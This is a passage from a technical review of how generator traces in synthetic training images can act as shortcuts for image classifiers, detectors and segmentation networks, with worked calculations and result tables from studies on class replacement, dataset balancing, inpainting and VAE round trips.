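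We would expect this if the network had partly learned to classify real images as frogs. The effect was weaker than with the security labels, where the classifier labeled nearly all real scans as tampered. One likely reason is that nine classes came from the same generator, so the network still had to learn their content to tell them apart, and some of what it learned carried over to photographs.

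Paxton and colleagues write that the replacement disturbed the balance of the training, and they do not attribute the result to a generator trace. Their measurements suggest a coarser cue. The generated images had a different distribution of brightness values from the photographs, and the classes with the largest differences tended to lose the most accuracy. A network could have used brightness, style or fine traces to single out the photographs. They also had a second generated copy of CIFAR-10, made with EDM, which trained classifiers almost as well as photographs did. Replacing one class in that copy would have shown whether the effect persists when the visible differences are small, but they don't report doing so.

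When they instead mixed photographs evenly into all ten classes, the frog problem largely disappeared. Replacing 10% of the generated images brought a large improvement, and with 30% to 40% replaced, the classifiers did nearly as well as those trained only on photographs.

### How much of a class can be generated

Developers more often add generated images to a class than generate all of it. A simple calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise hazards on equal numbers of hazard and safe images. A valid cue, such as whether an obstacle is visible, indicates the right class for 90% of the images in each class. A share $q$ of the hazard images is generated, all the safe images are real, and the classifier can always tell generated images from real ones.

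Every generated image in the training set shows a hazard, so those images are easy. For a real image, the odds of a hazard start at $(1-q)$ to 1, because only that fraction of the hazard images is real. If the honest cue points to a hazard, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9:

$$\frac{P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{real, cue})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{real, cue})} = 9\,(1-q)$$

When $q$ is above 8/9 (about 89%), the odds are below 1 even with the cue. The classifier with the highest training accuracy then labels every real image safe, so it misses every real hazard.

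With 1,000 images per class and $q$ at 95%, for example, 50 hazard images are real, and 45 of those show the cue. But 100 safe images also show it, so a real image with the cue is more likely to be safe. A classifier that labels every generated image a hazard and every real image safe is right for 97.5% of the training set, while one that uses only the cue is right for 90%. The first classifier would also score higher on a held-out test set with the same mixture.

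If a share $r$ of the safe images is also generated, the starting odds become $(1-q)/(1-r)$ to 1. When $r = q$, the odds are even and the effect vanishes, however many images are generated. This agrees with the good results Paxton and colleagues had when they mixed photographs evenly into every class.

The threshold rises with the accuracy of the honest cue, from 75% for a cue that is right 80% of the time to about 99% for one that is right 99% of the time. If a whole class is generated, no imperfect cue is strong enough to outweigh the fingerprint. The security-label classifier is an example of this with the classes swapped, and its scores of 0% and 100% match the calculation.

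The generated images in this example also fail to correct the class imbalance that a developer would add them to fix. The developer started with 50 real images of hazards and 1,000 safe images. The classifier can tell the generated images from real ones, so the odds that a real image shows a hazard are still 50 to 1,000. Giving each real hazard image 20 times the weight would correct the odds, but a developer who believes the training set is already balanced has no reason to do so.

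Actual networks may not behave like this ideal classifier. A network that cannot reliably detect the generator's trace will depend on it less. But Li and colleagues' account of training suggests that a network may rely on an easy cue even when combining it with the genuine cue would work better, so harm could begin below the threshold.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, measured how a small CNN's accuracy changes as a cue becomes more reliable. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images, one colour per class, and tested the network on images without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when each training image had a 50% chance of having its class's colour, 74.8% at 80% and 58.5% at 95%. At 100% it was 10.2%, chance level for ten classes. The network lost much of its accuracy before the cue became perfect. A generator's trace is much fainter than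 a coloured border, so these percentages may not apply to it.

### Adding generated images to balance a dataset

Generated images can also create a shortcut when every class contains some of them. Bird classifiers often rely on the background because most photographs of waterbirds show water and most of landbirds show land. Suppose a dataset has 90 waterbirds on water, 10 waterbirds on land, 10 landbirds on water and 90 landbirds on land. A developer could generate 80 images for each of the two small groups. All four groups would then have 90 images, and the background alone would no longer predict the bird.

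However, the background and the image's source together still predict the bird. All 80 generated images with water show landbirds, while 90 of the 100 real images with water show waterbirds. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, point out this problem and prove that adding generated images can never remove it from a dataset with such a bias.

In the bird example, the proof is short. Let $n$ stand for the number of real images in a group and $T$ for the total number of images in a class, including generated ones. If background and source together carried no information about the class, real images with water would have to make up the same share of both classes, and so would real images with land:

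$$\frac{n_{\text{waterbird, water}}}{T_{\text{waterbird}}} = \frac{n_{\text{landbird, water}}}{T_{\text{landbird}}}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{waterbird, land}}}{T_{\text{waterbird}}} = \frac{n_{\text{landbird, land}}}{T_{\text{landbird}}}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the totals and leaves 90/10 = 10/90, which is false. Generated images change only the totals, so no number of them can make both equations hold.

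The theorem describes the composition of a dataset and does not show that a network will use the combination. Its proof would still hold if the generated images were perfect copies of photographs. No network could then distinguish the sources, and the remaining bias would be harmless. The theorem also covers only adding images, so a developer can still balance the real part by discarding real images.

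Qraitem and colleagues propose training a network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the biased set of real ones. Each stage uses images from a single source, so the source cannot help predict the label. They compared this with two ways of mixing real and generated images, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same number of generated images for all three methods. One way adds generated images to the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, and the other adds a balanced generated set to the real one.

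The table shows their results on real images from SpuCo Animals, a dataset in which the background is misleading for some dogs and birds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of class and background. The figures are averages over bias levels from 95% to 99.9%, where the bias level is the share of a class's images that have its usual background.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy over groups |
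|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, with a balanced generated set added | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Mixed, with small groups filled up | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real images, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated images, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Training on generated images first was clearly best, but both kinds of mixing were much better than training on real images alone. If the networks had fully exploited the combination of background and source, they would have treated real images much as before, and the gain would have been small.

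The results on generated test images are consistent with this. When a developer adds generated images only to the small groups, the largest groups receive none. A network that strictly followed the rule "generated image with water means landbird" would therefore misclassify almost every generated waterbird on water. The mixed network's worst-group accuracy on generated images was 68.7%, compared with 89.2% for the network trained in two stages. The mixed network may have relied on such a rule to some extent, but it was far from following it strictly.

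The advantage of training in two stages may have causes besides the trace. Training on real images first and generated images second also keeps the sources apart. It raised the mean accuracy over groups by about 7 points, but its worst-group accuracy was no better than that of filling up the small groups. Finishing with real images evidently matters too, perhaps because the network then adapts to the kind of images in the test.

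Qraitem and colleagues also show that the mixed networks' internal features separate real images from generated ones more clearly. These networks attend to background objects and, in one generated picture, to a dog's malformed toes. Both observations are consistent with a shortcut, but they do not show how often an image's source affected a decision.

In another test, the team pixelated, blurred and added noise to generated face images, which should make them easier to recognise as generated. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 7 points with either kind of mixing and by 5.6 points with two-stage training. If the source cue were the main weakness of mixing, the difference between mixing and two-stage training might have been larger. However, the networks may already have recognised the source perfectly in the unaltered images, and the uncertainties, up to 13 points for one of the mixed results,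 are too large for a firm conclusion.

### Replications of two-stage training

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, ran the code for *From Fake to Real* on two face datasets and Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds. They used the original version of each dataset and a version in which 99.9% of the images followed the bias. They also tested a variant that trains the whole network on Stable Diffusion images and then adjusts only its last layer on real ones. They reported worst-group accuracies.

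| Dataset | Version | Real images only | *From Fake to Real* | Only last layer trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 63.7% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Waterbirds | 99.9% biased | 29.0% | 57.3% | 69.9% |
| CelebA | Original | 47.8% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| CelebA | 99.9% biased | 31.7% | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| UTKFace | Original | 74.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| UTKFace | 99.9% biased | 31.0% | 55.0% | 67.8% |

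*From Fake to Real* outperformed ordinary training in four of the six cases and did worse in two. Basu and colleagues suggest that training the whole network on biased images in the second stage can bring the bias back unless the settings are carefully tuned. Their variant learns its features from generated images and keeps them fixed after the first stage. Its good results in five of the six cases show that such features can work on camera images when all classes contain generated images. The variant also uses a second training loss, so the frozen features may not account for the whole improvement.

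The variant reached 89.3% on the original Waterbirds with a separate generator fine-tuned on each combination of bird and background. Using separate generators could have created a new shortcut within the generated set, but fine-tuning of this kind normally leaves Stable Diffusion's decoder unchanged, so the groups probably shared most of the decoder's traces. In the security-label experiment, Wimmer and colleagues instead trained a complete generator for each class.

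Basu and colleagues also report that mixing real and generated images in a single stage reduced accuracy, probably because the two kinds of image differ. They did not change the traces to test whether those caused the drop.

A medical replication had a similar result. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate chest CT slices with and without signs of COVID-19 for patients of a given sex and age group. They generated 2,000 images for each of the 20 combinations of sex, age group and diagnosis. They then trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19, either on a mixture of these 40,000 images and 500 real slices, or on the generated images first and then on 585 real slices.

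The classifiers were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. Training on the mixture gave an average of 0.696 over ten groups of patients and 0.157 for the worst group. Training in two stages gave 0.805 on average and 0.524 for the worst group. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real training slices scored 0.784 on average and 0.172 for its worst group.

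Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the order of training, since the two approaches used almost the same images. But the second stage also used a learning rate ten times lower. Real slices made up only about 1% of the mixed training set, so they had little influence whether or not the classifier could tell them from generated ones. The two diagnoses were equally common among the generated images, so generator traces were not a direct shortcut to the diagnosis. The result supports two-stage training for small real datasets but does not show what role the traces played.

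It also understates how much real data the method needs, because the team had fine-tuned the generator on 62,829 other real slices. Mixing worked well when the classifier had more real data. With 40,000 real slices and the same 40,000 generated ones, the average rose to 0.852 and the worst group to 0.31, both better than with real slices alone. Two-stage training was not reliably better than training on real data alone. When the generated images had the same imbalances as the real training set, its average performance stayed below that of the classifier trained only on real slices, however many real slices the second stage used.

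*SAGE* (2026) uses the opposite order, first training a network on real images and then retraining its last layer on a balanced set of generated images. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of up to 82.6%, compared with 62.8% when the balanced set was real. The paper partly attributes the difference to finer balancing and to the random removal of images from the real set. On Waterbirds, the real set was slightly better, at 89.7% compared with at most 88.6%. The networks evidently still worked on photographs even though their last layer was fitted entirely to generated images.

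Another remedy is to change the classifier. Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers, which learn what the images of each class look like and assign a new image to the class that explains it best. For images, they added noise to the test image and chose the class label with which a diffusion model removed the noise most accurately. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4%, with all networks trained from scratch. They did not test generator traces. If every training image of a class is generated, the trace is as consistent a feature of that class as the object itself, so nothing in the training data would lead a generative classifier to ignore it.

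### Cases where generated images helped a rare class

Several studies have added generated images unevenly without the failure that Wimmer and colleagues found. In one, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), the researchers selected medical images so that disease was much more common in one sex than in the other. They then generated one image for each real one, reversing the proportions of healthy and ill patients within each sex. As a result, within each sex, whether an image was real or generated strongly predicted whether the patient was ill.

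If 90% of the real images of men show the disease, for example, only 10% of the generated images of men do. The combined set is balanced, but a network that recognises generated images can learn that men in real images are probably ill and men in generated images are probably healthy. Its predictions for real patients would then be as biased as before. However, adding the generated images improved the classifier at every level of bias, even when the generator was trained on the biased data. The classifier may still have used the source of the images to some extent, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

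*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tests a more typical use of generated images, which is to supplement classes with few real examples. Facial phenotyping uses photographs of faces to help identify genetic conditions, many of which are rare. Adding generated faces to the rare classes raised mean per-class accuracy on real photographs from 87.2% to 89.2% at the best amount tested. In a related comparison, the gain was almost the same without extra weight on rare classes, so it probably did not come only from the change in class frequencies. The researchers selected the final networks using the same photographs they used for evaluation, so accuracy may be somewhat lower on new patients.

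*DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model to edit parts of real images, creating examples of rare groups, and reports better performance under changed conditions. It also filters out unsuitable images, partly by examining which regions influence a classifier. This filtering could remove images with obvious flaws, but it may not remove a trace shared by all the edited images.

These improvements are compatible with the calculation for hazards, because a generator's trace may do little harm when the class contains enough real images and their content is a strong cue to the class. The traces may also have been too faint for the classifiers to learn, or the classifiers may have learned the content first. None of these studies measured how well their classifiers could distinguish real images from generated ones, so we cannot determine which explanation is right.

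Disappointing results do not prove that a shortcut is present either. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), every class had 500 real images and 1,500 generated ones, so whether an image was real or generated could not predict its class. The generated images still brought only limited gains. Classifiers recognised generated examples more easily than comparable real ones, and the paper suggests that the generators mostly produced simple, typical examples of each class, which added little to what the network could learn from the real images.

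## Experiments where only the labelled object is generated

An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. It scores many regions of each image, most of which contain only background. When a developer pastes or inpaints generated objects into real photographs, the network can use the generator's trace to locate them, as in the earlier example of a generated pedestrian in a real street. It can do this even if every training image contains generated pixels and one generator made every class. The same applies to segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel.

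The network could detect a change in noise or sharpness between a region and its surroundings without recognising a particular generator's pattern. The change could appear at the edge, where real and inserted pixels meet, or in the texture inside. Neither cue distinguishes a generated cup from a generated bottle, so the network would still have to learn something about appearance.

### Pasted photographs

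Object detection had a similar problem before developers used generators for it. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (*Cut, Paste and Learn*, 2017) trained an object detector to find particular products, such as one brand of rice, in photographs of kitchens. They cut the products out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of indoor scenes at random positions, sizes and angles. The products and backgrounds both came from real photographs, so the images contained no generator traces, but the pasted objects had artificial edges.

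The team tried to hide these edges with Gaussian blending, which softens them, and Poisson blending, which also adapts the object's lighting to its surroundings. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) on 11 products in real kitchens. Average precision combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

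| Training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Pasted, no blending | 65.9 |
| Pasted, Gaussian blending only | 68.9 |
| Pasted, Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| Pasted, mixture of blending methods | 72.4 |
| Same, with each scene repeated in different blends | 73.7 |
| Same, with other pasted objects that have no label | 76.2 |
| Real kitchen photographs | 86.3 |

When a scene is repeated, every object stays in place and only the blending changes. A network that relied on one kind of edge would miss the object in the other versions. But a pasted object has some kind of edge in every version, so a network that responded to all of them would still find it. The unlabelled objects, which Dwibedi and colleagues call distractors, make this shortcut fail because they have the same kinds of edges but count as background.

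Dwibedi and colleagues conclude that without these measures the network concentrates on the edges and often fails to learn what the objects look like. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because blending also makes the training images more varied, and distractors teach the network to ignore similar products. Poisson blending also smooths edges, but used alone it lowered mAP by 7.5 points. Repeating scenes isolates the effect of the edges best, but it added only 1.3 points, and the team reports no repeated training runs for it.

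The total gain from blending, 7.8 points, was also smaller than the 10.6 points lost when the team left out overlapping objects. The gain varied by product, from 24 points for a tube of crisps to a slight loss for two others. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) still uses the method as a strong baseline for five object detectors and treats the choice of blending as a setting to tune.

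### How inpainting can confine the trace to the object

Inpainting with a latent diffusion model usually avoids a hard edge, because the model draws the object to fit the scene. In a common configuration, it has these steps:

1. The VAE's encoder compresses the whole photograph into a latent.
2. The software reduces the mask, which marks the region to redraw, to the latent's grid.
3. The diffusion model replaces the marked cells with new content and uses the rest of the latent as context.
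4. The decoder turns the whole latent back into pixels.

The VAE has now encoded and decoded the background too, so the decoder's traces cover the whole image and don't distinguish the object from the background. Only errors from the diffusion steps are confined to the object.

Many developers then add a step. Kupyn and Rupprecht (2024), in *Dataset Enhancement with Instance-Level Augmentations*, redraw the objects in a photograph one at a time and copy the original pixels back around each of them. For a single object, the result is

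$$x^{*} = x \odot (1 - M) + g \odot M$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $g$ is the decoded picture, $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They do this for image quality, since they found that repeated round trips quickly degrade a picture. Pobitzer, Janicki and colleagues (2024), in *Outline-Guided Object Inpainting with Diffusion Models*, restore the background for the same reason and smooth the seam with a Gaussian filter.

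Restoring the original background improves the photograph but confines the decoder's traces to the labelled object. The background also keeps the camera's noise and the effects of any earlier JPEG compression, both of which the new object lacks. Smoothing the seam does little to remove these differences. If an object is 100 pixels square and the filter affects only the outer five pixels on each side, 81% of the object's area is unchanged.

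### Locating inpainted regions

A forensic detector can learn to find these differences. *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) trained one to decide whether a generator had redrawn each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The detector builds on a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on photographs, that Guillaro and colleagues had already adapted to forensic work.

Earlier forensic detectors of this kind sorted regions into two classes, inpainted and real, and treated a background that had passed through a VAE's encoder and decoder as real. The decoder's traces therefore occurred in both classes. Doi and colleagues made such backgrounds a third class. With this change, the average intersection over union (IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area) across nine test sets rose from 0.51 to 0.55. When the pretrained network was frozen and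 two new transformer blocks were trained on top, it rose from 0.40 to 0.49.

The next table compares pixel-level F1 scores on pictures with a restored background and on pictures decoded as a whole. TruFor is an earlier forensic detector that looks for regions whose noise differs from the rest of the picture. FOSSIL and SAGI are collections of inpainted images.

| Forensic detector | Test set | Original background restored | Whole picture decoded |
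|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | FOSSIL | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| TruFor | SAGI | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| DinoLizer | FOSSIL | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| DinoLizer | SAGI | 0.64 | 0.40 |

TruFor's scores are what we would expect if restoring the background makes the object stand out. DinoLizer does better when the whole picture has been through the decoder, so it can evidently also detect some of the differences between newly generated content and content that was only encoded and decoded.

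Doi and colleagues still reached an IoU of 0.44 without forensic pretraining, when they froze an ordinary DINOv2 and trained only the two added blocks. An object detector built on such a network would therefore have access to the trace, like a classifier built on MAE, but would not necessarily use it.

### Redrawing every object in the training set

The calculation for hazards in the previous section implied that an ideal classifier should rely on the trace and miss real examples when a whole class is generated. Kupyn and Rupprecht created this situation in order to protect privacy. They redrew every car in COCO's training photographs, left the other classes real, and trained Deformable-DETR, a transformer-based object detector. Average precision at 50% overlap on real test photographs fell from 68.5 to 65.6 for cars, and by an average of 0.4 points for the other classes.

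An object detector that relied entirely on the trace would have missed nearly all the real cars. This one lost about three points, and that loss may also have come from the redrawn cars being less varied or less accurate than real ones. For example, the inpainting model sometimes replaced small or partly hidden objects with background, which would leave a "car" label on a patch without a car.

The traces on small cars may have been too weak to help. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, Kupyn and Rupprecht enlarged a crop to 512 pixels before redrawing it. If the crop was 64 pixels wide, shrinking it back would reduce the period of an eight-pixel pattern to one pixel, which is too fine for an image to represent. Larger cars did not go through this process, so it can explain only part of the result.

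Their experiments with salient object segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels of the most prominent object in a photograph, are harder to reconcile with a strong shortcut. They trained F3-Net only on redrawn versions of DUTS, a standard collection, so the generated area and the labelled area were nearly the same in every training image. On four sets of real photographs, the network's best F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.004 to 0.010 higher than when it was trained on the original photographs. Its score for how well the predicted shape matches the true one was slightly lower on three of the four sets.

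Kupyn and Rupprecht also used an existing segmentation network to make the labels of the redrawn objects more precise, which may have offset some harm. But better labels would not have helped a network that detected objects only by their generated pixels, because the test photographs contained none.

The drop in performance was larger on Pascal VOC, which labels several kinds of object. A segmentation network trained on redrawn objects had a mean IoU of 72.9%, compared with 77.3% for real photographs. One trained on DiffuMask, which generates entire images, reached only 57.4%. Entirely generated images have traces everywhere, so the traces cannot mark the object as clearly. The lower score must therefore have other causes, such as image content or label quality, which could also explain the smaller drop with redrawn objects.

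For ordinary training, Kupyn and Rupprecht redraw each object with a probability of 30%. The generator's trace still occurs only on objects, but about 70% of them lack it, so a network that relied on it would miss most of the labelled objects in training. Redrawing objects this way raised average precision on COCO by 1.0 to 1.6 points for three object detectors.

Pobitzer and colleagues provide some evidence about edges. They added 100 copies with redrawn objects to a set of 100 photographs, five for each of 20 classes. When they redrew the objects completely, segmentation precision fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points from a baseline of 9 to 10. When they kept a thin outline of the real object and redrew only the inside, it rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A network may learn real boundaries better when they don't coincide with the seam between real and generated pixels. However, the outline also helps the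 inpainting model generate an object that fits the mask, which makes the labels more accurate. The comparison provides little evidence about texture because the generated pixels were inside the object in both cases.

### Pasted and generated defects in steel

In *Generative adversarial network with object detector discriminator for enhanced defect detection*, Posilović, Medak and colleagues (2021) compared objects pasted into a real background with images generated whole. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find defects in ultrasonic scans of steel blocks. They had 2,278 real training scans and tested on 1,168 others that showed different defects.

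The pasted set consisted of scans without defects onto which defects cut from the training scans had been placed, at positions where the brightness differed by no more than 5%. The remaining difference was then corrected. For the generated set, a GAN generated complete scans from masks of the defect positions. An object detector trained on real scans helped train the GAN by comparing each generated scan with the corresponding real one. Each set contained 200,000 scans. Training on real scans alone gave an average precision of 70.96%.

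| Artificial scans | Used alone | With real scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted defects | 47.42% | 69.93% |
| Full GAN | 72.11% | 75.65% |
| GAN trained without the object detector | 62.22% | 69.3% |
| GAN whose discriminators did not receive the mask | 39.90% | 69.92% |

Posilović and colleagues suggest that artifacts in the pasted scans led the object detector to learn the wrong features, but they did not test which features it used. The comparison between pasting and the full GAN seems to support this explanation. The full GAN also generated the background, so its traces did not distinguish the defect from its surroundings.

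But the two weaker GANs also generated the whole scan. One did worse than pasting when used alone, and both did about as well as pasting when real scans were added. A poor result therefore does not require a trace confined to the label. For example, the GAN without the mask may have put defects in the wrong places, and the pasted set reused the same 4,283 defects many times. Real scans also made up only about 1% of each mixture, so they were unlikely to correct what the network had learned from the artificial ones.

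### Penalising dependence on generated pixels

A developer who composes an image knows which pixels are generated and can use this information in training. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, add a penalty to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$. With $M$ again equal to 1 on generated pixels, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\, \lVert M \odot \nabla_x f_y(x) \rVert^2$$

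where $f_y(x)$ is the network's score for the correct class $y$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_x f_y(x)$ measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Suppose the score is twice the value of a real pixel plus three times the value of a generated one. The gradients are 2 and 3, and the penalty is $9\alpha$. To reduce it, the network must give the generated pixel less weight.

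In the experiments with image generators, the generator changed the background and the object stayed real. The experiments compared a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs, one trained on the photographs plus edited copies, and one trained on the same images with the penalty. CUB contains photographs of bird species, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Training | CUB | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
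|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 70.8% | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| With edited backgrounds | 71.7% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| With edited backgrounds and the penalty | 72.0% | 84.4% | 80.7% |

The large gain on Waterbirds is weak evidence about generator traces because the penalty discourages any use of the edited background, and backgrounds in that dataset are misleading even when real. The gains on the other two datasets were less than one percentage point.

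A control on a different task shows that the penalty's benefit depends on the position of the mask and does not come simply from making gradients smaller. Nagano and colleagues pasted rectangles from one photograph into another and trained a network to locate birds. Accuracy was 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with it, but fell to 60.5% with a random mask and to 61.1% when the penalty covered the whole image.

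For edited images, the team estimated the mask by comparing each picture with its original and marking the pixels that had changed most. They report that many of these masks are inaccurate. An object outside the mask may also have decoder traces if the editing software decoded the whole picture and didn't restore the original pixels. Encoding and decoding change most pixels only slightly, so the comparison may not mark them.

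The method cannot solve the problem of generated objects in real backgrounds, because the object's shape and the generator's trace occupy the same pixels and a mask cannot separate them. Penalizing the network for using the generated pixels would discourage it from looking at the object at all, while penalizing it for using the background would direct it to the pixels that contain the trace. A better remedy would be to add distractors by redrawing patches of road or wall with the same generator and leaving them unlabelled, so that generated pixels no longer imply an object.

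### Real objects in generated backgrounds

Editing the background of a test photograph and leaving the object real would test reliance on the trace more directly. Researchers already make such images, but mostly as training data. For example, in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) keep the birds in Waterbirds and the animals in iWildCam and use Stable Diffusion to generate new backgrounds. They look for text prompts that produce images a classifier does badly on, then add these images to its training set. The classifier's errors on these images could come from the unfamiliar scenery as much as from the traces.

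A test of whether an object detector relies on the decoder's traces would have to keep the scene the same. Suppose a detector has been trained on generated pedestrians in real streets. Someone could pass a real street photograph through a VAE and then restore the original pixels of a real pedestrian, so that only the pedestrian lacks the decoder's traces, the reverse of the training images. If the detector had learned to use those traces, it should become less confident about the pedestrian and might detect objects in empty parts of the street. The same test on a detector trained only on photographs would show how much of the change comes from the slight loss of detail in the background. Yeo and colleagues and Nagano and colleagues instead judged their methods by accuracy after training, which cannot separate the effect of the traces from that of the new backgrounds.

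## Experiments that add generator traces to real images

Wimmer and colleagues failed to remove the fingerprints from their generated scans, but adding traces to photographs is easier. Passing every training photograph through a VAE adds them without changing the objects, backgrounds, labels or number of images. If a classifier trained on the result does worse on camera images, the cause cannot be a narrow range of subjects or objects that don't match their labels, which are possible causes with fully generated images.

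Guillaro and colleagues showed with their forensic detectors that a network can learn to detect the traces in such images. It is still unclear whether the traces affect a classifier trained for another task. Round trips leave weaker spectral peaks than full generation, so these experiments may understate the effect.

A round trip applied to every class is mainly a domain shift, not a shortcut in the strict sense. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that detect synthetic speech, applies the term "domain shift" to a change between training and use in something unrelated to the label, such as the telephone line that carried a recording. A uniform round trip could still create a shortcut if the decoder drew all fur in one way and all feathers in another, because a network could then learn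 to recognise dogs by the decoder's version of fur, which no photograph contains.

### Training on round-tripped photographs

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, encoded and decoded 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 500 from each of 200 classes, with the VAEs of three generators. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on unaltered photographs. They also trained and tested classifiers on images filtered to keep only high or only low frequencies. The table shows the percentage of real test images classified correctly.

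| Training images | Unfiltered | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| After the Stable Diffusion 1.5 VAE | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| After the SDXL VAE | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| After the Flux VAE | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The published description of the filters seems to swap the two names. The low-frequency images most likely keep only waves at least ten pixels long (up to a fifth of the Nyquist frequency), and the high-frequency images only waves shorter than 2.5 pixels.

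The round trip lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points for the ordinary classifier, about 14 for the high-frequency classifier, and 1.1 to 1.7 for the low-frequency classifier. The ordinary classifier presumably lost less than the high-frequency one because it could fall back on coarser information when the fine detail was unreliable. With 50 test images in each of 200 classes, each figure has a sampling error of almost half a point, so some of the low-frequency classifier's loss may be chance. In the study's main benchmark, training on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from class names gave 45.5% accuracy. That is a much larger drop, and the decoder alone explains little of it.

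The three VAEs had almost the same effect, which is surprising because Flux's VAE has 16 channels per latent cell and the other two have four. Flux's therefore stores four times as many numbers for the same photograph and should preserve more fine detail. Either the extra numbers don't preserve the detail that this classifier uses, or lost detail is not the main cause of the drop. A processing step common to all three versions, such as resizing, could also explain the similar results, but the appendix that reports the experiment doesn't describe how the team prepared the images.

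An earlier experiment on the whole ImageNet training set had a similar result. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) reconstructed the images with VQ-VAE-2, an autoencoder that replaces each cell of its latent with the nearest entry in a learned list. A ResNet-50 trained on the reconstructions classified 69.90% of real test images correctly, compared with 73.09% for one trained on the originals.

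Ravuri and Vinyals also measured image quality by FID. The reconstructions scored 8.69, worse than one set of BigGAN-deep images, which scored 7.42. But a classifier trained on those GAN images reached only 39.07% accuracy. The autoencoder's slight distortions evidently reduced accuracy much less than whatever was wrong with the GAN's images as training data.

*Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) reports the same kind of test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every run used the same initial weights, image order and random alterations, so only the reconstructed training images differed. At equal storage, the proposed autoencoder led to higher accuracy on the original test images in 11 of 12 comparisons. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the amount of compression. Either lost detail or generator traces could explain this, because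 a more faithful autoencoder should preserve more detail and also leave weaker traces.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A VAE round trip adds the decoder's traces but not those of the diffusion steps. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added both in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They mainly wanted to know whether a generator contributes anything beyond the images it was trained on. They therefore compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with relevant images retrieved directly from its training data, LAION-2B, which contains two billion captioned web images. They used each set of images to adapt CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to a particular classification task.

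The difference was largest for FGVC-Aircraft, a test of recognising aircraft types. CLIP's accuracy was 64.9% before adaptation, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after training on the same number of retrieved images. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

These figures come from linear probing, in which Geng and colleagues froze the adapted network and trained a new final layer on the benchmark's photographs. That step can compensate for part of the mismatch between generated and real images. Linear probing accuracy was about 72% with either 15,000 retrieved images or 500,000 generated ones. But when the team used the adapted networks without the new layer, accuracy was 39.5% with retrieved images and 28.9% with generated ones.

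To find out how much of the gap came from generator artifacts, the team altered the retrieved images with SDEdit, which adds random noise to an image and then has the diffusion model remove it. The prompt "a photo of" plus the class name guided the removal. The noise strength, from 0.1 to 1.0, sets how far the image goes through the model's noising process. The picture barely changes at low strength, but the model redraws most of it at high strength.

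On aircraft, training on images altered at even the lowest strength gave lower accuracy than training on the unaltered retrieved images. On ImageNet, accuracy did not drop significantly until the strength reached 0.5. From about 0.6, the alterations could change an aircraft's engines or rear wheels, which distinguish one type from another, while a cat remained recognisable as a cat. Training on images altered at 0.5 still gave clearly better results than training on fully generated images. Geng and colleagues conclude that artifacts and content errors both contribute to the weakness of generated images as training data.

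For aircraft, even images altered at a strength of 0.6 or more were better than fully generated ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because the altered images keep the original composition. This is plausible even at a strength of 1.0, because Stable Diffusion's noising process never completely erases the starting image.

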